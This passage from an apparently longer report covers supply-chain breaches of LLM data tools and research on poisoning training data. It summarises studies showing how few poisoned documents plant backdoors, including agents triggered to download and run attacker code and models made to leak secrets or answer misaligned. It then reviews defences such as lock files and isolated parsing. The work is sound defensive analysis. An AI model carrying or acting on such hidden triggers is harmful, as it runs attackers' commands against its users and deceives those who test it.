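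The lasting commercial damage looks modest. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. Two weeks later, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Both could be true if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or if its work for Meta had resumed without an announcement. In July, Mercor was discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October.

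### Whether anyone altered training data

Neither Mercor nor the maintainers of LiteLLM and Lightning have reported altered training data in the statements they published after these attacks. Trend Micro describes credential theft as the sole objective of TeamPCP's campaign. One month after the first attack, the Vect ransomware group was publishing data from victims whose credentials TeamPCP had apparently stolen. Poisoning a dataset would require more patience than stealing credentials and offer a less obvious reward.

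However, the same statements don't describe any test for altered data. Mercor's cover what the intruder accessed and downloaded. LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with the public source code, which is a good test of the software but can't show what an intruder did to a customer's files. Lightning AI told users to replace credentials, rebuild affected machines and review their logs, and LiteLLM gave similar advice, but neither suggested comparing training data with an earlier copy. The lack of reported tampering is therefore weak evidence that none took place, though the attackers' evident interest in money makes tampering less likely.

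Some stolen credentials could still give an attacker the write access needed to poison training data. An attacker with a key that can write to the training bucket could wait until filtering and deduplication have finished, then change a file. With a warehouse password that has similar permissions, an attacker could change tables that a company might later use for fine-tuning. Nobody has published a count of how many stolen keys had write access.

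Removing a malicious package doesn't revoke the credentials it has already stolen. At Mercor, the intruder kept access until 30 March, six days after PyPI quarantined LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that all credentials on any machine that installed the package were exposed, and looking for signs of further activity. For a data team, these would include changes made to the training data with those credentials after the installation and before the team revoked them.

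## Experiments on altering training data

Researchers have run controlled experiments on some of the four conditions for harm to a model. Most skip the early steps of an attack by giving the attacker a working login or putting the altered documents directly into the training set.

### Access to data through stolen logins

An MLOps platform keeps datasets, training jobs and finished models in one place, so a single account can often reach all of them. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson examined what an intruder could do with such an account on Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Both work for X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks on clients' systems.

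In one scenario, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login. In another, the attacker finds a BigML key in a public code repository. BigML's keys don't expire, so a stolen one works until someone revokes it. In a third scenario, the attacker takes a token from an engineer's workstation. None of the attacks relies on a flaw in the platforms.

The published evidence is stronger for theft than for tampering. Hawkins and Thompson say their full whitepaper demonstrates data poisoning, and *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats that valid credentials made poisoning possible on these platforms. But the examples in Hawkins and Thompson's article all involve copying models from Azure and Vertex AI or private datasets from BigML. Hawkins's later article, *Becoming the trainer*, dates the whitepaper to January 2025 and describes it as research on stealing models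 and training data, without mentioning poisoning. None of these accounts reports a model retrained on altered data.

An intruder could still very plausibly alter the data. Data scientists use these platforms to upload and replace datasets, so a login with ordinary editing rights should be enough. At most, the IBM work supports the second condition for harm, write access. It does not show whether a change would survive later filters and affect a model.

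*Becoming the trainer* also covers Amazon SageMaker and MLflow, and its scenarios are stronger evidence because X-Force Red had carried them out in client engagements. In one, a stolen token let the team edit a project file in a code repository. The training environment fetched the new version and ran it, which gave the team control of the training machine. Such machines often have credentials for a company's main data stores in their environment variables.

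Hawkins also describes "model poisoning", but uses the term for hiding code in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model, which doesn't change what the model has learned. In this scenario, the attacker needed only read access to SageMaker, provided the same credentials could write to Amazon's S3 storage. The standard AWS permission used normally covers every bucket in the account, so the attacker could probably also have rewritten any training data stored there.

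### The 250-document result

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which few attackers could insert. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities collaborated on the study.

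The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They repeated each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

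Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of more than 50 corresponded to visibly degraded text.

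The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

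In the example corpus of 100 million web pages, 250 documents would be one in 400,000. Filtering and deduplication leave only 3.8 million documents in the final pool, so if all 250 survived, or if an attacker added them after those steps, they would be about one in 15,200. A random spot check would seldom find one. The pool has 3.2 billion tokens, about half as many as the smallest dataset in the study, so applying the result to it requires extrapolating slightly beyond the tested range.

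An outsider who publishes web pages, or takes over addresses that a dataset already lists, would probably need more than 250 documents. At the example's average survival rate of 3.8%, about 6,600 pages would have to enter the crawl for 250 to reach the pool. A quality filter would presumably remove pages of gibberish at a higher rate than average. The researchers avoided this problem by putting the documents directly into the training data. An attacker who controlled a storage or tokenization tool could do the same.

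Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours. In the first, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from a half-finished copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the percentage. When they put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update, the attack needed more of them to succeed. The researchers suspect that a model has to learn the behaviour over several updates.

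The other behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. The researchers produced it by poisoning fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train an existing model on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse such requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the models still refused, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

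The study didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive all the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German-switching test, at least 1,700 further steps on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. The researchers also didn't test agentic behaviour, such as making a model run a harmful command, or anything more complicated than the three responses described here. They state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

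It is also unclear how widely the constant-number rule applies. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that changes a model's opinion of a chosen person or institution. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, and the researchers conclude that success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. But both datasets were 40% poisoned, so the comparison shows only that doubling the number brought no benefit, which could also happen if 2,000 examples were already more than enough. The "250 documents" figure is therefore best read as a result about simple backdoors, mostly in pretraining, and not as a minimum for every kind of attack.

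### Backdoors that survive later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up the two main questions Souly and colleagues had left open, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from the web corpus FineWeb, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3. They poisoned up to 0.1% of those tokens. The team then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands, using supervised examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, all with clean data.

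The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual punctuation, which an attacker would have to put in the agent's input. The other was file paths containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines.

| Model size | Success with the file-path trigger | Success with the rare-string trigger |
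|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are for the finished agents, at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and with the more effective of two styles of poisoned document. The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. This is a reasonable measure of danger because a real agent would encounter the trigger many times, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it was on a single attempt. An agent that produced the command in 8% of attempts at every request would score about 93%.

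Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. On a standard set of clean requests, the poisoned agents never produced the command, and their general abilities matched those of unpoisoned models. The backdoor was also hard to detect right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Later training on clean data revealed the backdoor but did not remove it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path trigger's success rate reached 92.0% after the supervised examples and barely changed during the two remaining stages.

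The main experiment used 100 million tokens of poisoned text, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried much lower rates. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command. That is close to the amount of poisoned text in the gibberish experiment, but each low-rate test was run only once, and occasional success is a much weaker result than a reliable backdoor. The largest model was also small by current standards, but the attack's success rose steadily with model size, so there is little reason to expect bigger models to be safer.

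As in the earlier study, the poisoned documents were added to a corpus that someone else had already filtered. The most effective ones were written as ordinary technical prose and varied in topic and style, so they might well have passed a quality filter and near-duplicate detection, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested data poisoning in the fine-tuning of agents that learn from traces, which are recordings of earlier agents' actions. When 1% of the traces were malicious (454 samples), a web-browsing agent obeyed the trigger 99.1% of the time. The poisoned agents completed ordinary tasks as well as clean ones did, and off-the-shelf data-screening tools failed to stop the attack. The study also considers an attacker who tampers with the environment where the traces are recorded instead of the dataset itself. That is closer to a compromised data-preparation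 tool, but the 99.1% figure comes from traces inserted directly into the dataset.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

A team that finds a suspicious batch of data might test it by training a small model on that batch alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows how this test could make a harmful batch look safe. In the paper's experiments, poisoned examples that had almost no effect by themselves created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples.

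The researchers first told Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses that consisted of numbers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on those examples, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model responded in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

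Longer training doesn't explain the difference. A model trained for the same number of steps on only the poisoned lists gave no German answers. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

The researchers' explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned lists cannot tell whether German belongs with number lists or with the name Michael. Training tends to favour the explanation that requires the smallest change to the model, and here that is the number lists. Because ordinary questions don't involve number lists, the German never appears. The clean lists rule out that explanation and leave only the name. A simple statistical model expresses this as

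*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀),]

where *L* is the fraction of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to changing what it associates with the task and with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, whereas adding 95,000 more poisoned ones leaves it at 3%. These results are close to the measured ones, but that isn't a real test of the formula, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

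The effect also appeared with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at small tasks, paired with an instruction that explicitly asked for cheating. Under that instruction, 4.3% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned (harmful or hostile to human interests) before training, and 6.7% were after training on only poisoned examples. The rate rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks. Under a normal instruction, it stayed at about 4.5%. These are the highest rates that each run reached, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect.

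The effect depends on several conditions. The poisoned examples need a feature that the clean ones lack. Removing the names from the number lists eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. The clean examples also have to resemble the poisoned ones, since replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate to zero. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. Apart from a small image classifier, the tests used two language models of modest size, and nearly all the tests updated only a small set of added parameters. None involved pretraining, so it isn't known whether the effect occurs in a web corpus.

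An attack similar to the number-list experiment might be possible in synthetic-data pipelines. Software that relays prompts to a model, such as LiteLLM, could add a hidden instruction, and the answers might look entirely normal. In this type of experiment, though, the model that writes the data and the one that learns from it must share the same starting point, which would often not be true in practice. Clarke and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

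Together with the pretraining studies, these results mean that clean data doesn't reliably dilute a poison. Adding clean data made little difference to the gibberish backdoor and strengthened the German one. It did help in earlier work that Clarke and colleagues review, where a hidden preference almost stopped passing to the student model when a quarter of the examples came from an unbiased model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned.

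### Interference that leaves the documents unchanged

Training also depends on random numbers. They determine which examples go into the test set, the order in which the rest are used for training, and the model's initial parameters. They also control dropout, a technique that temporarily switches off parts of the network during training. A computer usually produces these numbers with a pseudorandom number generator, which starts from a value called a seed and calculates a sequence that only looks random. Anyone who knows the seed and the method can calculate the whole sequence.

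Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, explain how an attacker could exploit the random numbers used in training by controlling the seed, a library that supplies the numbers, or the training framework. Every document would stay the same, so a checksum of the dataset would still match, but the attacker could influence what the model learned, for instance by choosing the order of the examples.

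Research on this kind of malicious training code dates back to at least 2019, the year of a work Prabhu and colleagues cite on sabotaging a model's initial parameters. A 2021 study found that reordering training data could slow training or plant a backdoor, and a 2022 study planted backdoors through the random changes that developers make to training images. Two papers from 2024 showed how attackers could use dropout to make a model treat some classes unfairly, and how they could tamper with a random number generator to make a model seem more resistant to attack than it was.

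The new contribution is mainly a survey of current software and a defence. The survey found that Keras, a popular interface for building neural networks, always used the same text as its default seed. TensorFlow Federated, which trains a model across many users' devices, based the seed for its privacy-protecting noise on the server's clock. An attacker who could estimate the start time to within ten seconds would have about 10 million possible seeds to try, which a computer can do easily. The attacker could then subtract the noise and might be able to reconstruct users' private data.

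The defence, RNGGuard, replaces unsafe random functions in PyTorch or checks their output with statistical tests. The researchers tested it on ResNet20, a small image classifier, by tampering with the function that sets the network's initial parameters. RNGGuard detected the change, and after its repair the classifier reached 21.37% accuracy, compared with 21.09% for an unattacked one. This supports the defence, but the researchers did not report how much the tampering harmed the classifier, so the experiment provides little evidence of how damaging the attack would be. It also didn't involve an LLM.

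*DiffusionHijack* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, and argues that inspecting a model's parameters would not reveal the attack. It is still unknown whether an attacker could steer an LLM in a chosen direction through random numbers alone. Preventing the LLM from learning properly would presumably be easier, but developers would also be more likely to notice.

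Malicious code that runs during training can steal secrets from the training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, consider a company that downloads a model and its custom code, then fine-tunes the model on private data using machines with no outside connection. The malicious code searched the data passing through the model for secrets such as passwords and access keys, and made the model memorise them. The attacker could later recover them by asking the finished model the right questions.

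In the standard test on a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model, the attack recovered the exact secrets more than 98% of the time, with limited loss of performance on the model's intended task. The attack's code changed the data after the team had filtered and tokenized it, so the filters could not remove the change. The attack also got past code audits and other defences that the researchers tried.

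Of these experiments, this one comes closest to connecting malicious code with a changed LLM. However, it assumes the victim has agreed to run the model publisher's code, and it doesn't exploit an unpatched flaw in a data tool. The researchers found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required this permission, so the assumption is realistic. The attack also made the model leak data, which is a different harm from giving users wrong or dangerous answers.

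### The missing end-to-end experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed an LLM by exploiting a flaw in a data-preparation tool, and none seems to begin with a tampered release of such a tool. Each study assumes some of the conditions that a real attacker would have to meet.

| Experiment | What the attacker had at the start | Largest language model | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
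| Hawkins and Thompson | A valid login | None trained | Access to stored datasets and models |
| Souly and colleagues | Documents already in the training set | 13 billion parameters | A backdoor after pretraining |
| Hu and colleagues | Documents already in the training set | 4 billion | A backdoor after pretraining and clean later training |
| Clarke and colleagues | Examples already in the fine-tuning set | 8 billion | A backdoor that depended on clean data |
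| Li and colleagues | Code that the victim had agreed to run | 8 billion | Secrets memorised during fine-tuning |
| Prabhu and colleagues | Control of a random function | None trained | Detection of the tampering |

The gap doesn't make the complete attack implausible, because some of the connections between these experiments need little proof. If an attacker's code runs inside the process that writes a corpus, it can add 250 documents. Training a model on those documents has the same effect whether they came from a web page or a compromised library.

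This gap makes the probability of the complete attack very hard to estimate. The 92.7% success rate, for example, applies to one trigger in one model after all the poisoned text had reached training. Nobody has measured how often attackers who break into a data tool can also write to the corpus, or how often their changes reach the training run.

The third condition, survival, has the least evidence. Even if the inserted text passed every filter, the developer might rebuild the corpus from clean source files before training, or an engineer might notice an unexpected document count. But if the developer kept reusing the same stored corpus, the intruder would need to succeed only once.

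A research team could test much of this without attacking a real company. It could install a vulnerable version of a text extractor in an isolated pipeline, use the flaw to insert documents with a harmless trigger, and then run the usual filters, deduplication and training. The 600-million-parameter model in the 250-document study needed 12 billion tokens. At the example corpus's rates, that would take about 375 million crawled pages, which is substantial but well within reach of a group that can pretrain models. The team could measure how much protection the intervening steps provide by repeating the test with the documents inserted at extraction, after deduplication and after tokenization.

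## How LLMOps teams are told to secure the tools

Most advice to LLMOps teams covers the early steps of an attack, including how to keep an attacker's code out of the data tools and limit what that code could do if it gets in.

Much of the guidance comes from two security communities. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in August 2025, lists measures and free tools for each stage of the machine-learning life cycle. OpenSSF says the tools are examples and may not be the best available. OWASP's AI Exchange organises its controls by threat. Both guides are voluntary, as are the Secure Software Development Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NIST's 2024 supplement for generative AI.

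Binding rules are rarer. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 22-01, issued in 2021, ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, with a default deadline of two weeks for recent flaws. The directive did not cover private companies, whose teams are more likely to have obligations under their contracts. OWASP suggests using contracts to set suppliers' security duties and their liability for compromised data or models.

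The table compares six common controls with the three ways in.

| Control | Malicious input file | Tampered release | Stolen credential or open service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Shows which workers have the flaw | Shows which workers have the release | Little effect |
| Lock file with hashes | None, and can keep an old flaw in place | Blocks it until someone updates the lock | None |
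| Private mirror | None | Blocks it if the mirror delays or reviews releases | None |
| Scanning and patch deadlines | Blocks known flaws once the team patches them | Catches only releases already reported | Little effect |
| Isolated parsing | Confines the attacker to one batch | Prevents theft but not changes to the text | Leaves few secrets to steal |
| Short-lived credentials | Limits what the attacker can reuse | Limits what the attacker can reuse | Stolen keys expire, but open services stay open |

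### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a system's components. The two most common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and tools such as Syft can generate the list automatically. An entry normally gives a component's name and version, and often its dependencies and a hash of its files.

OWASP recommends listing transitive dependencies too, so that a team can search the list when a new CVE appears. For a pipeline built on DataTrove, a list of only the packages the team chose would leave out Trafilatura, lxml and libxml2. Even a full list of Python packages might leave out libxml2, because lxml's prebuilt packages contain a compiled copy of it.

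OWASP says that to be useful, such a list should show who made each claim and when, what the list covers and how complete it is, and evidence that a reader can check, such as hashes. It also says the team should update the list whenever something important changes. Even then, the list "blocks nothing until an organization builds a gate", such as a launcher that refuses to start a worker containing an unapproved package.

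Even without a gate, an SBOM is useful after an attack. A team with an accurate one could have quickly found every worker that had elementary-data 0.23.3 installed, including those where the malware ran even though no job used the package.

OpenSSF found that CycloneDX did not yet cover key parts of machine-learning pipelines. The gap matters more for models and datasets, which need entries of their own, than for data tools, which are mostly ordinary software packages.

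### Lock files and private mirrors

A Python project often states its requirements loosely, for instance by accepting any recent version of lxml. A lock file fixes the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies, and can record a hash of each file the installer may download. In hash-checking mode, pip hashes each download and stops if the result doesn't match the recorded hash.

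This keeps out any tampered release published after the team made the lock file. It also catches a substituted file with the right name and version number. The fake torchtriton package would have failed the check because its contents differed from the genuine package's.

Teams can pin other software in the same way. The elementary-data attacker replaced the container image labelled `latest`, and the Trivy attacker redirected version tags. An attacker can't redirect a hash to different code, so a team can instead identify a container image by its digest, which is a hash of its contents, and a GitHub action by its commit hash.

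If a tampered release is available when someone creates or updates a lock file, the file records the malicious version's hash, and the installer will then accept only that version. A lock file also covers only what the installer downloads. It doesn't cover NLTK's language models, fastText's classifiers or the attention code that Transformers fetched from Hugging Face, which are downloaded separately, often while a program is running.

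A private mirror is a package store that the company runs. Workers install packages only from the mirror, and a firewall stops them from contacting PyPI. OpenSSF advises teams to use tools from trusted, approved sources where practical and to guard against packages with deceptively similar names. A mirror lets teams enforce both practices in one place.

A mirror that copies every release from PyPI immediately will pass on a tampered one just as quickly, and it may keep serving its stored copy after PyPI has removed the original. Holding new releases for several days, or until someone approves them, would block most of the tampered releases described earlier.

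The mirror also has to give the company's own package names priority over public ones. OpenSSF describes an attack in which someone publishes packages with names resembling a company's internal dependencies, and the company's build system downloads them.

### Scanning and patch deadlines

A vulnerability scanner compares the versions of installed software with databases of known flaws. OpenSSF's examples include Dependency-Check, which scans a project's libraries, and Dependency-Track, which monitors components and sends an alert when someone discovers a flaw in one. Continuous monitoring is especially useful for a pipeline that runs the same container for months, since people can discover new flaws long after the team built the container.

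OWASP recommends patch deadlines based on severity, because an alert protects nothing until someone installs the fix, but it leaves the number of days to each organisation. OpenSSF wants the patching procedure to cover all development tools, which would include data-preparation libraries that are not shipped to customers.

CVSS scores don't reflect the risk to training data, so a data team would do better to set patching deadlines based on whether the vulnerable code handles untrusted files and what the process running it can change.

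When a team can't install a fix in time, or none exists, OWASP suggests restricting the tool, isolating it further, monitoring it more closely or temporarily turning off the affected function. For instance, a team using the Java Parquet library could set the key server's address itself while waiting for Apache to fix the token flaw.

Scanners can't detect a flaw that isn't in their databases, such as the way Hugging Face's loader handled HDF5 files, or a tampered release that no one has reported. OpenSSF suggests fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it fails. This could reveal a parser flaw before it has a CVE number.

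Attackers can also get in through a scanner, as LiteLLM's use of Trivy showed. A team can reduce this risk by running the scanner in a separate step that has no access to publishing keys or cloud credentials.

### Isolated parsing

OWASP recommends testing models from less trusted sources in an isolated environment. The same precaution makes sense for parsers, because they routinely open files from unknown sources.

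In one possible arrangement, a coordinating process downloads a batch of pages into a folder. A new worker with no network access and no credentials reads the pages and writes the extracted text to a second folder. Another process, which has the storage key but never parses a raw page, checks the format and size of the output and copies it to the corpus. The coordinator then deletes the worker.

An attacker who exploited a parser in this worker would find no cloud credentials and couldn't contact the metadata endpoint, submit jobs to a Ray cluster or send stolen data out. The HDF5 file read that exposed Hugging Face's credentials would have returned little of value here.

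However, the attacker could still change the text. In the 100-million-page example, each of 1,000 tasks handles 100,000 pages, of which about 3,800 reach the final pool. The gibberish backdoor needed only 250 documents, so control of one worker might be enough if the inserted text survived filtering and deduplication. Smaller batches would give the attacker fewer pages to change, but they would help much less against a tampered release, which would run in every worker.

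A container alone may not be a strong enough barrier, because it shares part of the host machine's operating system. At Hugging Face, the agents got from one worker to full control of the machine it ran on. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is generally harder to escape, but it takes longer to start and uses more memory.

Some tools need network access. A downloader has to reach the web, and LiteLLM needs internet access and keys to model services. A team can still limit the addresses each tool may contact. A strict list of allowed addresses would have stopped the March malware in LiteLLM from sending out the secrets it stole.

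### Short-lived credentials

A short-lived credential expires automatically, often within minutes or hours, while a long-lived key works until someone revokes it. When a short-lived credential expires, the machine gets a new one by proving its identity to the cloud provider or build platform.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the tampered release of LiteLLM in October 2026 to a master key that someone had put in a public code repository in May. The key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens and eventually to the release. A key that expired after an hour would have left an attacker much less time to find and use it.

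LiteLLM has since switched from signing its releases with a stored key to keyless signing, in which the build system obtains a certificate valid for only a few minutes. This leaves no permanent signing key to steal, but an attacker who controlled the build system could still request a certificate.

Teams should also restrict what each credential allows. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* recommends tokens with narrow permissions, to limit what one bad package can access. In a data pipeline, the downloader can have read-only access to Common Crawl, and only the process that writes the corpus needs permission to change it. Storing the keys in a secrets manager doesn't limit access if a single process can read them all.

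Short credential lifetimes don't help while the attacker's code is still running on a machine that can request new credentials. An hour would also be plenty of time to add 250 documents to a corpus. Short lifetimes also don't protect a Ray cluster that requires no credentials.

### The conflict between pinning and patching

A lock file blocks security fixes as well as tampered releases, so a team that never updates the file keeps every flaw in its installed versions.

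Many teams compromise with a waiting period, also called a dependency cooldown. The installer or mirror ignores each release until it has been public for a set time, such as seven days. Real Python explains that the wait protects against malicious new releases, while a separate audit checks installed versions for known flaws.

A seven-day wait would have blocked all the tampered releases of 2026 whose removal times are known. The LiteLLM, elementary-data and Lightning releases of March and April were all removed within hours, and LiteLLM's maintainers withdrew the October release the same day.

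But the same rule delays security fixes by a week unless the team exempts them, and Real Python says that attacks arrive within hours of a fix and sometimes before it. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. Minutes after the proposed fix became public, someone was testing Madhavapeddy's web server for that flaw.

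An attacker can test a web server immediately, but a parser in a data pipeline may be harder to reach. If the pipeline reads a Common Crawl archive collected before a security fix was published, the pages can't contain an attack based on that fix, though they could contain one from somebody who already knew about the flaw. A service that accepts uploads or fetches live pages could be attacked as soon as the fix is published.

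Waiting to install the new release makes sense when it is more likely to be malicious than the old flaw is to be exploited during the wait, assuming the damage would be similar either way. A team will seldom know either probability, but it can usually work out whether a stranger could reach the faulty code and base its decision on that.

| What the new release does | Example | Reasonable decision |
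|---|---|---|
| Adds features only | A routine update to PyTorch Lightning | Wait seven days |
| Fixes a flaw the pipeline doesn't expose | Unstructured's web-address flaw, if the team gives it only saved files | Wait seven days |
| Fixes an exposed flaw that the team can avoid temporarily | Unstructured's Outlook flaw, if the team can stop processing those files | Turn off the function, then wait |
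| Fixes an exposed flaw with no practical workaround | Ray's Parquet flaw, if the team must read strangers' Parquet files | Test the fix in an isolated worker and install it the same day |

When a team makes an exemption, it should update only the affected package and whatever the fix requires. Rebuilding the whole lock file would let other new releases skip their waiting periods too.

An attacker could abuse the exemption by labelling a tampered release an urgent security fix. The team could require confirmation from an independent source, such as the CVE catalogue, but confirmation can take months, as it did for Unstructured's Outlook flaw. A team that installed every update after seven days would have had that fix long before the CVE entry appeared, but a team that kept its old lock file until a scanner raised an alert would not. The waiting period therefore works best when the team updates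 regularly, so that updates are only delayed.

A waiting period also depends on someone detecting the malware before it ends. A user was the first to report the March versions of LiteLLM. If almost everyone waited a week, fewer users could notice a problem. Automated scanners, like the one that apparently flagged elementary-data, would still check new releases.

In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in a released version that teams still use. Nisimi, a security researcher, calls these backport gaps. Bressers says that finding them used to be very hard and is now very easy. Attackers can presumably find them too. A team that depends on the unfixed release has no update to install and must rely on the kinds of stopgap OWASP suggests.

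### Private early release of fixes

In October 2026, LiteLLM (2026), the company behind the library, announced that it would send fixes for the most severe flaws to selected users before publishing them. It argues that anyone can now identify a flaw from its public fix by asking an AI model to compare the old and new code. The company therefore expects attacks to begin when a fix is released, even if no security advisory has been published.

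The company had already tried this approach on a critical flaw in its proxy server. An attacker who could reach the server over the network could become its administrator without logging in, and in some configurations could then run code on the machine. The flaw affected only installations with an enterprise licence.

On 6 October, LiteLLM put the corrected versions in a private package store and began giving enterprise customers credentials to download them. It published the fix and the advisory on 27 October. LiteLLM calls the trial a success because customers had time to upgrade before attackers had the information they needed. Its announcement doesn't include the number of customers who upgraded in time.

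During the trial, LiteLLM had to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of the three weeks adapting fixes to older versions and testing them. Telling every customer about the fix and making sure they had installed it was even harder, so the fix stayed private for a week longer than planned.

That flaw put no users of the free version at risk, so the trial didn't test the main objection to the policy. If a future flaw affects everyone, free users will keep running vulnerable software while paying customers have the fix, and they won't know to apply a stopgap such as blocking outside access to the proxy server. Many teams that generate synthetic data could be in this position, since the library is free to install.

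If the flaw stays secret, free users may lose little by waiting for the fix. An immediate public fix would reach them sooner, but it would reach attackers at the same time. Free users are at risk if information leaks while only paying customers can install the fix. An attacker could buy a licence or steal a customer's download credentials, then compare the private version with the public one to find the flaw.

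An attacker might not need the corrected code to exploit a flaw. Madhavapeddy found that AI agents could work out how to exploit the cohttp flaw from a rough idea of what it was. A notice telling many customers about a severe flaw in LiteLLM's login system could reveal just as much. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's post as a call for faster patching and releases, because keeping a flaw secret no longer delays attackers for as long.

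LiteLLM says it will still publish every fix and is considering how to support free users through the private store. It later opened a permanent version of the store and said that fixes for the most severe flaws from a recent security review would go there first. The security company Trail of Bits did the review in partnership with OpenAI. Some of those flaws may affect free users too.

*Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) reports that the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now wants people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where the developers will treat them as ordinary bugs. Bressers supports this because open-source projects are struggling with the number of security reports. The policy is compatible with LiteLLM's, which keeps only the most severe flaws private. LiteLLM's experience also suggests that a small project couldn't keep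 every flaw private.

### Notebooks and ad hoc installs

Most of these controls are designed for software that enters a pipeline through a build process. When a data scientist installs a package from a notebook, the installer may ignore the project's lock file and take the newest versions of the package and its dependencies directly from PyPI. It may also ignore the team's waiting period if that is set in the project's configuration.

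The team's SBOM for the original container no longer matches what is installed, and a scanner that checks only the code repository won't detect the new package. The package also runs with the notebook's permissions, which may include access to the training data. OpenSSF gives the example of a data scientist who installs a tampered visualisation library to monitor a training run. The library works as expected but also sends out the training data.

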